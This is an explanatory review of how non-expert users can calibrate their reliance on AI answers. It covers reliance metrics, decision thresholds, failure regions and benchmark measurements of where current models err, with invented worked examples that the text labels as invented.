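# How much non-experts need to know about AI errors to rely on AI appropriately

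## What calibrated reliance is and how it is measured

AI systems give answers of uneven quality, and people usually cannot tell from an answer alone whether it is right. For example, a patient who has had a headache for three days might ask a chatbot whether it could be serious. The chatbot replies that the symptoms fit a tension headache and suggests rest and a common painkiller. The patient can accept the answer, check it (by calling a nurse line, say), or reject it and go to a clinic. Accepting it takes no extra effort now but may lead to serious harm if the chatbot is wrong. Checking takes time, and rejecting a correct answer means an unnecessary afternoon in a waiting room.

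To choose well, the patient needs some idea of when the chatbot is likely to be wrong. How much someone with no medical or technical training needs to know is an open question. Much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from research on autopilots and factory controllers.

### Reliance and trust

Reliance is the observable behaviour of acting on an AI's output, whereas trust is an attitude that people can hold without acting on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automated systems, gives the standard account of the difference. In this account, beliefs about a machine influence trust, trust influences the intention to use the machine, and people act on that intention if circumstances allow. Circumstances often don't allow it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because engaging it takes too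 long. People may also rely on a system they distrust, as when a patient with no doctor within reach follows a chatbot's advice.

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), describe two ways reliance can go wrong, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people stop monitoring it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, and they attribute much of it to false alarms. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after a navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

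Researchers now mostly speak of over-reliance and under-reliance. Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong when the user could have rejected or checked it. Under-reliance is rejecting AI output that is right when the user's own answer is worse. Calibrated reliance avoids both: the user relies more where the AI is more likely to be right, and accepts only when that likelihood justifies the stakes. The stakes matter as much as the likelihood. An answer with a 95% chance of being right is good enough for choosing between two painkillers and probably not good enough for ruling out a bleed in the brain. (The probability above which accepting pays is the acceptance threshold.)

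Lee and See also recognized that trust can be right on average and still be of little use. They separated calibration, the match between trust and what the machine can do, from resolution, how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and from specificity, whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. Suppose the patient's chatbot is excellent on first aid and poor on drug interactions, and the patient trusts it moderately on everything. That level of trust may be correct overall, but it doesn't help the patient decide whether to rely on the next answer.

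### Knowing how a system works and knowing when it errs

A mental model is a person's working picture of a system. Two people can each have a good mental model of the same system but know different things about it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two questions, "How does the system work?" and "When does the system err?" It focuses on the second and calls the answer the error boundary, which separates the cases the AI gets right from those it gets wrong. For example, a patient who asks a chatbot about headaches has some idea, drawn from guesswork and experience, of which questions it gets wrong. Where that idea doesn't match the actual error boundary, the patient accepts errors or turns down good advice.

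Learning how a system works may not help people find that line. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested a closely related question with 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a video on how to use an assistant, and half watched a longer one that also explained how it works. Everyone then wrote a cover letter under time pressure with an assistant rigged to make some suggestions with spelling and grammar mistakes. The people who had seen the explanation did better on a quiz about the system and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more errors, and they accepted more of the faulty suggestions per word written.

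Rismani and colleagues suggest this may reflect overtrust, in which people who feel they understand a tool become less watchful. The evidence for that is thin, because the analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests, and a pilot with eight people had found the opposite difference. But better knowledge of the mechanism clearly did not help people catch mistakes.

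Researchers do not always distinguish between the two kinds of knowledge. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies, found that the field uses the term "mental model" inconsistently. Some studies examine how users think a system behaves, some examine how users think it works inside, and others find that users understand AI through analogies or picture it as human-like. A mental model of AI failure, meaning a user's beliefs about when an AI is likely to be wrong, is narrower than any of these.

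### First answer, advice, final answer

In the usual experiment, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and 20 of them used a procedure like this.

The first answer is there for a reason. If the patient already thought "tension headache" and the chatbot agrees, the final answer reveals nothing about reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. Only disagreement is informative. When the question has two possible answers and the two sides disagree, one of them must be right, which leaves four outcomes. A participant who started out wrong can switch to the AI's correct answer or stay wrong; a participant who started out right can hold firm or let the AI talk them out of it. From these,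 researchers compute two ratios, set out for example by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also uses the person's first answer, given before they see the AI's advice, to calculate how well the person and the AI would have done if their information had been combined in the best possible way. Researchers can then compare actual results with that ceiling.

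Beyond this, studies differ in how they score reliance. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that check only whether the final answer follows correct advice and departs from incorrect advice, ten that use the two ratios, and two that measure whether the AI's influence did good or harm. For example, suppose the patient wrongly suspects a tension headache, the chatbot wrongly agrees, and the patient keeps that answer. The first method counts this as over-reliance, although the patient would have made the same mistake alone, while the two ratios exclude the case.

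In 20 of the 22 studies the participants were novices, often crowd workers on tasks that had little to do with their lives, and seven studies used a simulated AI. Nearly all the measures assume a question with one right answer and a user who either accepts or rejects the AI's answer. Chatbot replies rarely fit this, because users can accept only part of them (the patient might follow the advice to rest but not the advice about the painkiller). The three-step scheme also has no separate step for checking. Records of real conversations avoid the artificial setting but leave out the user's initial and final answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they show what users type next but little about their beliefs or later decisions.

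### Accepting less without judging better

Suppose the patient asks the chatbot 100 questions and it answers 80 correctly. The patient then reads a news story about chatbot mistakes, becomes wary, and asks another 100 questions, of which the chatbot again answers 80 correctly. The numbers below are invented.

| | AI right (80 answers) | AI wrong (20 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient accepts | 72 before the story, 48 after | 18 before, 12 after |
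| Patient rejects | 8 before, 32 after | 2 before, 8 after |

Accepted errors fall from 18 to 12, so a researcher who counted only over-reliance would report that the news story cut it by a third. But the patient now also rejects 32 correct answers, up from 8, and the accepted answers are no more accurate than before (48 of 60 are correct, compared with 72 of 90, which is 80% in both cases). The patient has become warier of all the chatbot's answers without learning where it fails. The change avoided six accepted errors but added 24 needless rejections, so it was worthwhile only if accepting an error is more than four times as bad as rejecting a correct answer.

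Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out signals from noise, gives the two things separate numbers. Let *H* be the share of right answers that the user accepts and *F* the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.9 becomes about 1.28). The first number, sensitivity, measures how well the user tells right advice from wrong. The second, the criterion, measures the general leaning, with negative values for a user inclined to accept. The patient's sensitivity is zero before the story and zero after it, and only the criterion moves, from −1.28 to −0.25. In the terms of *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), over-reliance is a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion is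 one too strict.

Real experiments produce the same ambiguity, sometimes in the opposite direction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised a score of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, and the explanations' effect on following advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The same pattern would appear if most of the advice was right and people followed it a little more often, without getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

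Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied the method to more than 41,000 judgements in ten datasets, from skin cancer diagnosis to fake hotel reviews. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Those rates give a sensitivity of about 0.4, which means people were weak at telling good advice from bad, and a criterion of about 0.6, which means they leaned strongly towards their own first answer. Under-reliance was therefore a large part of the problem, which is easy to miss when discussion focuses on gullible users. However, the advice in these datasets was only a label or a probability, and people may respond differently to a chatbot that gives arguments. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently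 Wrong?*, found conversations with a language model considerably more persuasive than a one-line hint.

### Three measures, three results

Researchers judge AI users by how often they and the AI together reach the right answer, how much they say they trust it, and how well they can predict its errors. The same person can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Team accuracy depends heavily on how good the AI is. Berger and colleagues write it as a sum of three cases. Let *h* be the person's accuracy alone and *a* the AI's, and let *H* and *F* now count only the cases where the two disagreed at first. If the person and the AI err independently, and the person never abandons an answer that both share, then

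team accuracy = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *h*)*aH*

The terms cover the cases where both are right, where the person rightly keeps their own answer, and where the person rightly switches. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a person is right 60% of the time. Someone who accepts all the advice without judging it has *H* and *F* equal to 1 and scores 90%, the same as the AI. Someone who follows advice at the rates Berger and colleagues observed scores about 71%, despite having some ability to tell good advice from bad. Accuracy alone therefore favours the uncritical user, who would do very badly with a worse AI, or on the one question in ten where an error does serious harm.

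Measuring accuracy alone can also miss differences in how people use AI. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI that recommends an answer with AI organised around hypotheses. Participants were about equally accurate with either, but those given recommendations asked for less evidence before deciding, and expertise in the subject did not prevent this.

Self-reported trust predicts behaviour only loosely. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of .425 between trust in the AI and following its advice, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in following advice. Even a trust score that predicted reliance perfectly would not show whether that reliance was appropriate. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of tests and scales, argues that it is also necessary to know whether trust changes with evidence of the system's performance and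 whether the user's action fits the risk of the task.

Skill at predicting errors comes closest to what the patient needs, but it too can fail to affect decisions. Everyone in Rismani and colleagues' experiment noticed that the assistant made spelling and grammar mistakes, yet some of those mistakes appear to have ended up in the letters. A person may know where a system is weak but be too hurried to act on that knowledge, or may have no better answer.

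A belief about AI errors is useful if it helps people make better decisions, taking into account the harm from both accepting wrong AI advice and rejecting correct advice. Showing that the belief lowers trust or makes people accept less advice is not enough.

### What "minimal" means, and five candidates

A minimal mental model of AI failure is the smallest set of beliefs that improves decisions in this sense, is usable under time pressure, and remains useful when the AI model changes. A patient with a headache at two in the morning will not work through a long list of known weaknesses. Companies also regularly replace the models behind their chatbots, and knowledge about the old model can then do harm. Bansal and colleagues describe earlier work in which an update to a more accurate model could make people and AI do worse together, because the new model erred on cases where users had learned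 to trust the old one.

Five kinds of information for the patient are worth comparing. The first is an overall accuracy figure, for instance that the chatbot gets nine in ten such questions right. The second is a short list of failure regions, which are describable groups of cases in which the chatbot errs much more often than elsewhere. The third is a confidence signal with each answer, indicating how likely that answer is to be right. The fourth is a rule to verify every answer that meets some condition, such as any advice to put off seeing a doctor, however convincing it sounds. The fifth is a correction to the habit of judging AI by human standards, explaining that a chatbot can fail at things people find easy and succeed at things they find hard.

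## How little a user needs to know, in theory

The patient could learn a single accuracy figure for the chatbot in seconds. A list of its weak spots would take longer to learn and would still omit some errors. Whether the list is worth the extra effort depends on how much it improves the patient's decisions, which we can calculate with a simple model of gains and losses.

### The acceptance threshold

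Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right. Accepting a right answer gains *G*, accepting a wrong one loses *L*, and rejecting leaves the user with 0. On average, accepting yields

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

which is more than 0 when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold. In the experiments for *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues paid participants 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and took away 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, so the threshold was 16/20, or 0.8.

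The formula comes from medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic version, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The two formulas are the same if *G* replaces *B* and *L* replaces *H*.

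Djulbegovic and colleagues also point out that doctors' actual thresholds often differ from the calculated ones, perhaps in part because the original model left out how the people deciding value benefits and harms. AI users can differ in the same way. If one user minds errors twice as much as another, so that *L* is 32 instead of 16, the threshold rises to 0.89. An AI that is right 85% of the time is then good enough only for the user who minds errors less, although both know the same thing about it.

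### Adding a check

The patient can also call the nurse line. Suppose a check costs *c*, always reveals whether the answer is right, and leads the user to drop it if it is wrong. Checking then yields *pG* − *c*, which beats accepting blindly when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

Checking is better than accepting when the average loss from uncaught errors is larger than the cost of checking, and better than rejecting when *pG* > *c*. With the 4-cent and 16-cent stakes and a check that costs 1 cent, the user should reject answers with less than a 25% chance of being right, accept those above about 94%, and check the rest. The range where checking is best narrows as checking costs more. It disappears at 3.2 cents, leaving only the threshold of 0.8 between rejecting and accepting.

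Doctors face the same split when a test is available. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes one probability below which doctors rule the disease out without testing and another above which they treat without testing. Medical tests can be wrong, which moves both thresholds, and the checks a patient can make can be wrong too. A check that catches only half of the wrong answers, and never rejects a right one, is worth half as much as a perfect check. For an answer with an 85% chance of being right, it is worth 1.2 cents instead of 2.4.

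### When the user already has an answer

Rejecting the AI's answer often means falling back on one's own. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derive the threshold for a user who can either accept a recommendation or solve the problem alone. A right decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs *β*, solving the problem takes effort worth *λ*, and the user solves it correctly with probability *h*. Accepting pays when the AI's chance of being right is at least

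*h* − *λ*/(1 + *β*)

If deciding without the AI takes no effort, the stakes don't matter, and the user should follow whoever is more likely to be right. If it does take effort, the AI can be less accurate and still be worth following, but this allowance shrinks as mistakes become more harmful. Suppose a user never errs, but the effort offsets half the value of a right decision. The AI's probability of being right must then reach 0.75 if a wrong decision loses as much as a right one gains (*β* = 1), and 0.95 if it loses nine times as much (*β* = 9).

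This formula treats the user as equally accurate on every case. It also ignores what the user thought before seeing the AI's answer, which is useful evidence. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headache needs a doctor, and suppose that the user and the AI make their mistakes independently. If the AI's accuracy is *a* and the two disagree, the odds that the AI is right are

[*a*/(1 − *a*)] ÷ [*h*/(1 − *h*)]

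When an AI is right 85% of the time and a user 60%, disagreement lowers the AI's chance of being right to 79%, and agreement raises it to 89%. If the user has to choose between the two answers after a disagreement, the AI's is still much better, because the user's has only a 21% chance of being right. But if the user can put the decision off without penalty, waiting is slightly better, because 79% falls just short of the 80% threshold.

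The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that people and AI make errors independently, but the same symptom may well mislead both. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) drops this assumption but assumes that both parties are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 90% of the predictions either makes with 90% confidence come true. It proves that any fixed rule for combining the two predictions will do worse than the less accurate party in some settings, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party.

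A small invented case shows how this can happen to the sensible-looking rule "follow whoever is more confident". There are 15 yes-or-no questions:

- On nine, the person and the AI are both 90% sure of "yes", and both are right.
- On four, both lean 60% towards "no", and "no" is right for two of them.
- On one, the person is 90% sure of "yes", the AI leans 60% towards "no", and the answer is "no".
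- On the last, the roles are reversed and the answer is again "no".

Both parties are calibrated, and each alone gets 12 questions right. The rule gets 11 right because it picks the more confident party's answer, which is wrong on both questions where the two disagree.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that such rules usually fail. One exception is that a party who is completely certain, and calibrated, can safely overrule the other. For example, if the chatbot's advice assumes that the patient takes no other medicines and the patient takes two, the patient can reject it without knowing anything about AI. Peng and colleagues conclude that, without such certainty, combining two judgements safely requires either independent errors or data on how the two parties perform on the same cases, but few patients have either.

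### What one failure region is worth

Return to the user with no answer of their own and stakes of 4 and 16 cents. An AI is right in 85 of every 100 cases. One region, say questions about drug interactions, holds 20 of the cases and 10 of the 15 errors. Inside it the AI is right half the time, and outside it about 94% of the time. Two smaller regions hold 10 cases each. The AI fails one time in five in the first of these and one time in ten in the other. (All the numbers are invented.)

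| What the user does | Average earnings per case |
|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1.0 cent |
| Rejects answers in the large region | 2.2 cents |
| Also rejects where the AI fails one time in five | 2.2 cents |
| Also rejects where the AI fails one time in ten | 2.0 cents |
| Knows exactly which answers are right | 3.4 cents |

One rule gives the user half the possible benefit of knowing where the AI fails. Another rule, for the region where the AI is right 80% of the time, adds nothing because 80% is exactly the threshold for accepting an answer. The next rule makes the user worse off. It correctly describes a weakness of the AI, but following it means rejecting nine right answers to avoid one wrong one. These gains and losses don't include the effort of remembering the rules.

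*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposes two numbers for deciding which failure patterns are worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the AI's errors that fall in a given region of cases. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the region divided by the number of right ones. The large region has a coverage of 10/15, or 67%, and an error ratio of 10/10, or 1. The region with one failure in five has a coverage of 13% and an error ratio of 0.25.

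A region needs both high coverage and a high error ratio. "Any question at all" has 100% coverage, but its error ratio is only 15/85, or 0.18. Stringham and colleagues make the same point about a pattern such as "complex problem solving", which might include many errors but also many correct answers.

They leave the minimum error ratio to the people involved, and use 0.5 (one answer in three wrong) in their own analysis. They add that 0.33 might seem too low to bother with in general but could matter in medical diagnosis. By the threshold formula, rejecting a whole region is worthwhile when its error ratio exceeds *G*/*L*, which is 0.25 with the stakes above. A cut-off of 0.5 suits a user who loses twice as much from an error as they gain from a right answer.

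The number of regions that pass the test depends on the model. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each required. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chatbot model, five skills had an error ratio of at least 0.5, and together they accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the later GPT-4o, only one skill did, and it accounted for 11.2% of the errors. Newer models have since replaced both, but the comparison suggests a general problem with lists of regions. As a model improves, the list may get shorter, and a user who knows it may still miss most of the errors.

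Knowing the region is also worth less when checking is cheap. If a check costs less than 1 cent, the best policy in the example is to check everything, so a list is no use. Above 1 cent, the user does better to accept answers outside the large region unchecked, and so needs to know where that region is.

### Regions that people can recognise and learn

The 2.2-cent figure is for a user who always knows whether a question belongs to the large region. Accepting an answer inside the region loses 6 cents on average, and rejecting one outside it forgoes 2.75 cents. A user who spots only half of the region's 20 cases and wrongly rejects 20 answers outside it therefore avoids losing 60 cents but forgoes 55.

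*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem from the designer's side. In its model, people decide whether to hand a task to an AI by the category it appears to belong to, and they can't tell cases within a category apart. The best AI for such people can be an arbitrarily better partner than the AI that performs best on its own. It follows that listing "drugs that affect the same liver enzyme" as a weak spot would help a pharmacist but not most patients, who can't tell which drugs those are.

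Bansal and colleagues had earlier formalized the idea. Their error boundary is a function *f* that takes a case *x* and the AI's output *h*(*x*) and returns "true" if the output is right and "false" if it is wrong. The user's mental model is a second function, *m*, which estimates the value of *f* from *x*′, the features the user can see. These may differ from the features the AI has. For instance, a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take the prescribed tablets, while the AI has only the medical record.

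They name three properties that affect how easily people can learn the boundary:

- Parsimony means that few conditions describe the errors. "Wrong for older patients with high blood pressure" is simpler than "wrong for older patients with high blood pressure or younger patients with low blood pressure".
- Stochasticity is the amount of randomness that remains once the user knows the conditions. A boundary has none if the AI always fails when the conditions hold and never fails otherwise.
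- Dimensionality is the number of features that describe each case, any of which might turn out to matter.

In their experiments, people generally did better with simple, clean boundaries and few features. The boundary in the worked example is simple but far from clean, since half of the answers in the large region are right and one in 16 outside it is wrong. Over 20 questions, a typical user would see three errors, two inside the region and one outside. If three yes-or-no features describe each question, there are 12 possible rules that predict an error from a particular combination of values for two features. With ten features there are 180, and three errors are far too few to choose between them. A user is therefore unlikely to discover even this very useful rule unaided, so somebody would have to supply it.

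### Relying too much, or on the wrong answers

Users can lose money in two ways here, by accepting too many answers or by accepting the wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates them. Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. Their ceiling is what an ideal decision-maker would earn from the same information, and they break down a person's shortfall from it with four quantities:

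- the baseline, which is what the ideal decision-maker would earn by always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better;
- the benchmark *R*, which is the ceiling itself, reached by choosing case by case;
- *Rᵐ*, which is what they would earn if they had to follow the AI as often as the real person did, but could choose the cases;
- *B*, which is what the real person earned.

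With Δ for the difference between benchmark and baseline,

reliance loss = (*R* − *Rᵐ*)/Δ

discrimination loss = (*Rᵐ* − *B*)/Δ

This applies to the example if rejection takes the place of the user's own answer and region membership is the only available information. The baseline is then 1.0 cent, the benchmark 2.2 and Δ 1.2. Someone who accepts everything has a reliance loss of 100% and no discrimination loss. Someone who rejects 20 of every 100 answers at random relies on the AI exactly as much as the ideal decision-maker does, but earns 0.8 cents, less than the person who accepts everything. Their reliance loss is zero and their discrimination loss is 117%.

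Guo and colleagues also judge decisions by what the person could have known. They count following advice as correct if the advice was more likely to be right than the person's own answer, even if it turned out to be wrong. Under the usual definitions that Raees and Papangelis collected, following wrong advice is a failure even if the advice had a 95% chance of being right.

They reanalysed three published experiments. In one, on law school admission questions, participants relied on the AI somewhat too much, and the original researchers had suspected that this was why explanations failed to help. But over-reliance cost the participants little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust it less would have gained them almost nothing. (Guo and colleagues estimated the benchmark from the experiment's own data, which tends to set it too high, but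 a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.)

In another of the experiments, on spotting fake hotel reviews, participants who saw the AI's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw highlighted words as an explanation. This result is more surprising, because a figure that is the same for every case wouldn't seem to help people tell cases apart. One possible reason is that people's confidence in their own answers varies. Someone who knows that the AI is right 85% of the time can keep their own answer when they feel more than 85% sure of it and switch otherwise.

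### Why average quality can mislead

An accuracy figure is an average over test questions that someone chose. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why users may encounter more errors than this average suggests.

In the model, questions lie along a line, with similar questions close together. The AI has the right answers at randomly placed points and estimates the answers between them by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next. The true answers wander unpredictably between these known points. For a question at distances *d*₁ and *d*₂ from the nearest known points on either side, the expected squared error is *d*₁*d*₂/(*d*₁ + *d*₂), which is small near a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. The user can't see where the known points are.

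Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres. A walker who can tolerate only 6 metres should stay off the bridge, even though it looks safe by the engineer's average. The effect is stronger when known points fall at random, because a user's question then lands, on average, in a gap twice as long as the average gap.

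This gives a threshold for a user who must decide once, for all questions, whether to use the AI. Let *k* be the number of known points per unit of length and *q* the largest expected squared error at which using the AI is still worthwhile. The user should adopt the AI only if *q* is at least 1/(3*k*). A user who could see the expected error for each question would do better, because they could use the AI near the known points and avoid it elsewhere. By Gans's formula, when the first user just breaks even, the second gains about a third of what a flawless AI would be worth.

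Better models do not remove the problem. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but people still spend 80% of the walk on the longer spans. Gans suggests that this is why models keep failing in surprising ways even as their test scores rise.

The model is purely theoretical, and its factor of two holds only if the test gives every gap equal weight and users' questions spread evenly along the line. Real questions probably cluster around common topics, where training data is plentiful, so the average could be too pessimistic for people who ask about those topics. Even if the factor of two does not hold, the average is useful only to the extent that the test questions match the user's own.

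### What each kind of information must assume

Users who know only the AI's overall accuracy and have no answer of their own can only accept everything or reject everything. In the worked example, the AI's 85% accuracy is above the threshold, so they accept everything and earn 1.0 cent a case if their questions resemble the tested ones. If half of a user's questions come from the large failure region, the AI is right only 72% of the time, and the user loses 1.6 cents a case by trusting the 85% figure.

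A short list of failure regions holds up better after such a change. A user who rejects answers in the large region still benefits if half of their questions fall there. But the list works only if the user can recognise each region, its error ratio exceeds *G*/*L*, and the region is still weak. Suppose an update cuts the errors in the large region from ten to one. A user who keeps rejecting answers there now gives up 0.6 cents a case, and may never find out because they no longer try the AI on such questions. Gans calls this an abstention trap.

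With a confidence signal, users would not need to remember anything about the AI. If the signal showed 50% inside the large region and 94% outside, a user who knew only their own threshold would earn the full 2.2 cents. Calibration alone is not enough, because a signal that showed 85% on every answer would be perfectly calibrated but no more useful than knowing the AI's overall accuracy.

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that, in some situations, a rational user who also has their own opinion cannot work out the best policy from an AI's confidence, even if that confidence is informative and calibrated. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that the task is easier if the AI's confidence and the user's are perfectly aligned, meaning that a "yes" outcome never becomes less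 likely as both grow more confident of it. The user then needs only one cut-off for the AI's confidence at each level of their own. With five levels of user confidence and ten of AI confidence, that means learning five cut-offs instead of the right response to 50 combinations. The analysis assumes that the user learns the right answer after every decision, which patients often don't.

The user must also apply the threshold, unless the AI can do it for them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and that a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For *t* = 0.8 the penalty is 4, the same ratio as 16 cents to 4 cents. However, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models failed to abstain as they should when penalties rose, although their stated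 confidence stayed steady. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) has since reported the first successful training of a single model to answer or abstain according to a target in the user's prompt. Its stated goal is to reach the target accuracy across all the questions the model answers. Such an average can mislead users. The AI in the worked example meets an 80% target while answering everything, including the questions on which it is right only half the time.

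A rule for when to check answers requires much less knowledge of the AI. If answers are right 85% of the time and a check costs 1 cent, the user should check whenever an error would cost more than about 7 cents. This assumes that checks are affordable and catch most errors. Asking the same chatbot again may not catch them. The rule also assumes that users can tell when a lot is at stake. The patient may not realise that a headache could be serious, and the chatbot's reassuring answer makes them less likely to.

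The last candidate, a correction to the habit of judging AI by human standards, helps only users who have the habit and act on it. Suppose a user rejects the AI's answers to the 20 hardest-looking questions in every 100. They earn 0.8 cents a case if the AI is as accurate on those questions as on the rest, and 0.2 cents if it makes no errors on them. If they drop the habit and accept every answer, they earn 1.0 cent a case. To earn more, they need to know where the AI fails or check its answers.

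## Measurements of where current AI systems fail

The worked example used invented failure regions. Real ones have become harder to find because the best models now get most ordinary test questions right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by Google researchers, collects questions that models still sometimes get wrong. The researchers started from AI mistakes that people had posted on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries and at least three out of four people solved it without tools. They then wrote variants of each question with different names, wording or layout but the same task, which produced 544 questions in 136 families of four.

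### Right once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues asked each of 18 models every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. A single unaided person was right on 91% of the original questions, so the best models make errors less often, even on questions chosen to make models fail.

The consistency score is much stricter than single-try accuracy. For each question, it is the probability that four of the six answers, drawn at random, are all right. Six right answers give a score of 1. Five give 1/3, because ten of the 15 possible draws include the wrong answer. The score for a family is the product of the scores of its four questions. A model that gives 23 right answers out of 24 in a family therefore has a single-try accuracy of 96% and a consistency score of 33%. The five best models average 86% on the consistency score, ranging from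 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

For someone who asks one question once, the chance of a right answer is still the single-try figure. The consistency score matters to them because they usually judge a chatbot by how it did on similar questions before. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the question families that produced any errors did so on only one of their four questions. The model answered the other three correctly all six times, so a user who had tried only those three would have seen no errors.

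Asking the same model again may not help. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, and it got at least one right answer in four tries on 97.9% of questions. Nearly all its errors were on questions that it almost never got right. Less capable models are more erratic. GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, went from 75% on single tries to 85% when one right answer in four tries was enough. A second chatbot is also a weaker check than it seems, because models from different companies often fail on the same question. In one set of four similar questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, but models rarely failed the other three.

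### Pictures as a failure region

Misreading a picture, an error that can be described briefly, caused about 73% of the wrong answers. Most of these errors involved misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) or miscounting objects (23%). An AI judge assigned these causes, and a second judge from another company agreed with it in 84% of cases. The 73% partly reflects the choice of questions, since 58% of them include a picture, but the models were also less reliable on those questions. The nine best models had consistency scores of 83% to 97% on text questions and 64% to 89% on questions with pictures.

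Letting a model reason for longer, which many chatbots offer as a setting, does little to make it more consistent on visual tasks. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3 points on visual ones.

Visual tasks have high coverage, in Stringham and colleagues' sense, but a low error ratio. Averaged over all 18 models, single-try accuracy on the original questions was 83% for visual tasks and 98% for mathematical and rule-following ones. The error ratio for visual tasks, wrong answers divided by right ones, is therefore 17/83, or about 0.2. With stakes of 4 and 16 cents, a user benefits from rejecting every answer in a region only if its error ratio is above 0.25, so a user with no other source would still do better to accept the answers on visual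 tasks.

Accepting a visual answer without checking it costs an average of 2.7 cents in uncaught errors, compared with 0.3 cents for the mathematical and rule-following tasks, so a check that costs 1 cent is worthwhile only for the visual answers. For example, if the patient photographs a strip of painkillers and asks the chatbot how many are left, counting them takes a few seconds and guards against a mistake that the chatbot is relatively likely to make.

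Models probably make errors less often in everyday use than on this set, which contains only questions that some model had already failed. However, 16 of the 18 models tested came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the failures are less likely to be specific to the models used to choose the questions.

### Whether easy questions are safe

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied several families of language models, all since superseded. The models did better on questions that people found easy, but they made errors at every level of difficulty. A non-expert who trusted them on easy questions and was careful only with hard ones could therefore still accept wrong answers. Later models tended to give a plausible wrong answer where early ones had often avoided the question, and people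 checking the answers frequently missed the mistakes.

Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that models now make fewer errors on easy questions but still make some. Four out of four people solved 86 of the original questions, and at least one model failed at least once on 60 of them. The types of task that people found harder tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 types. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models.

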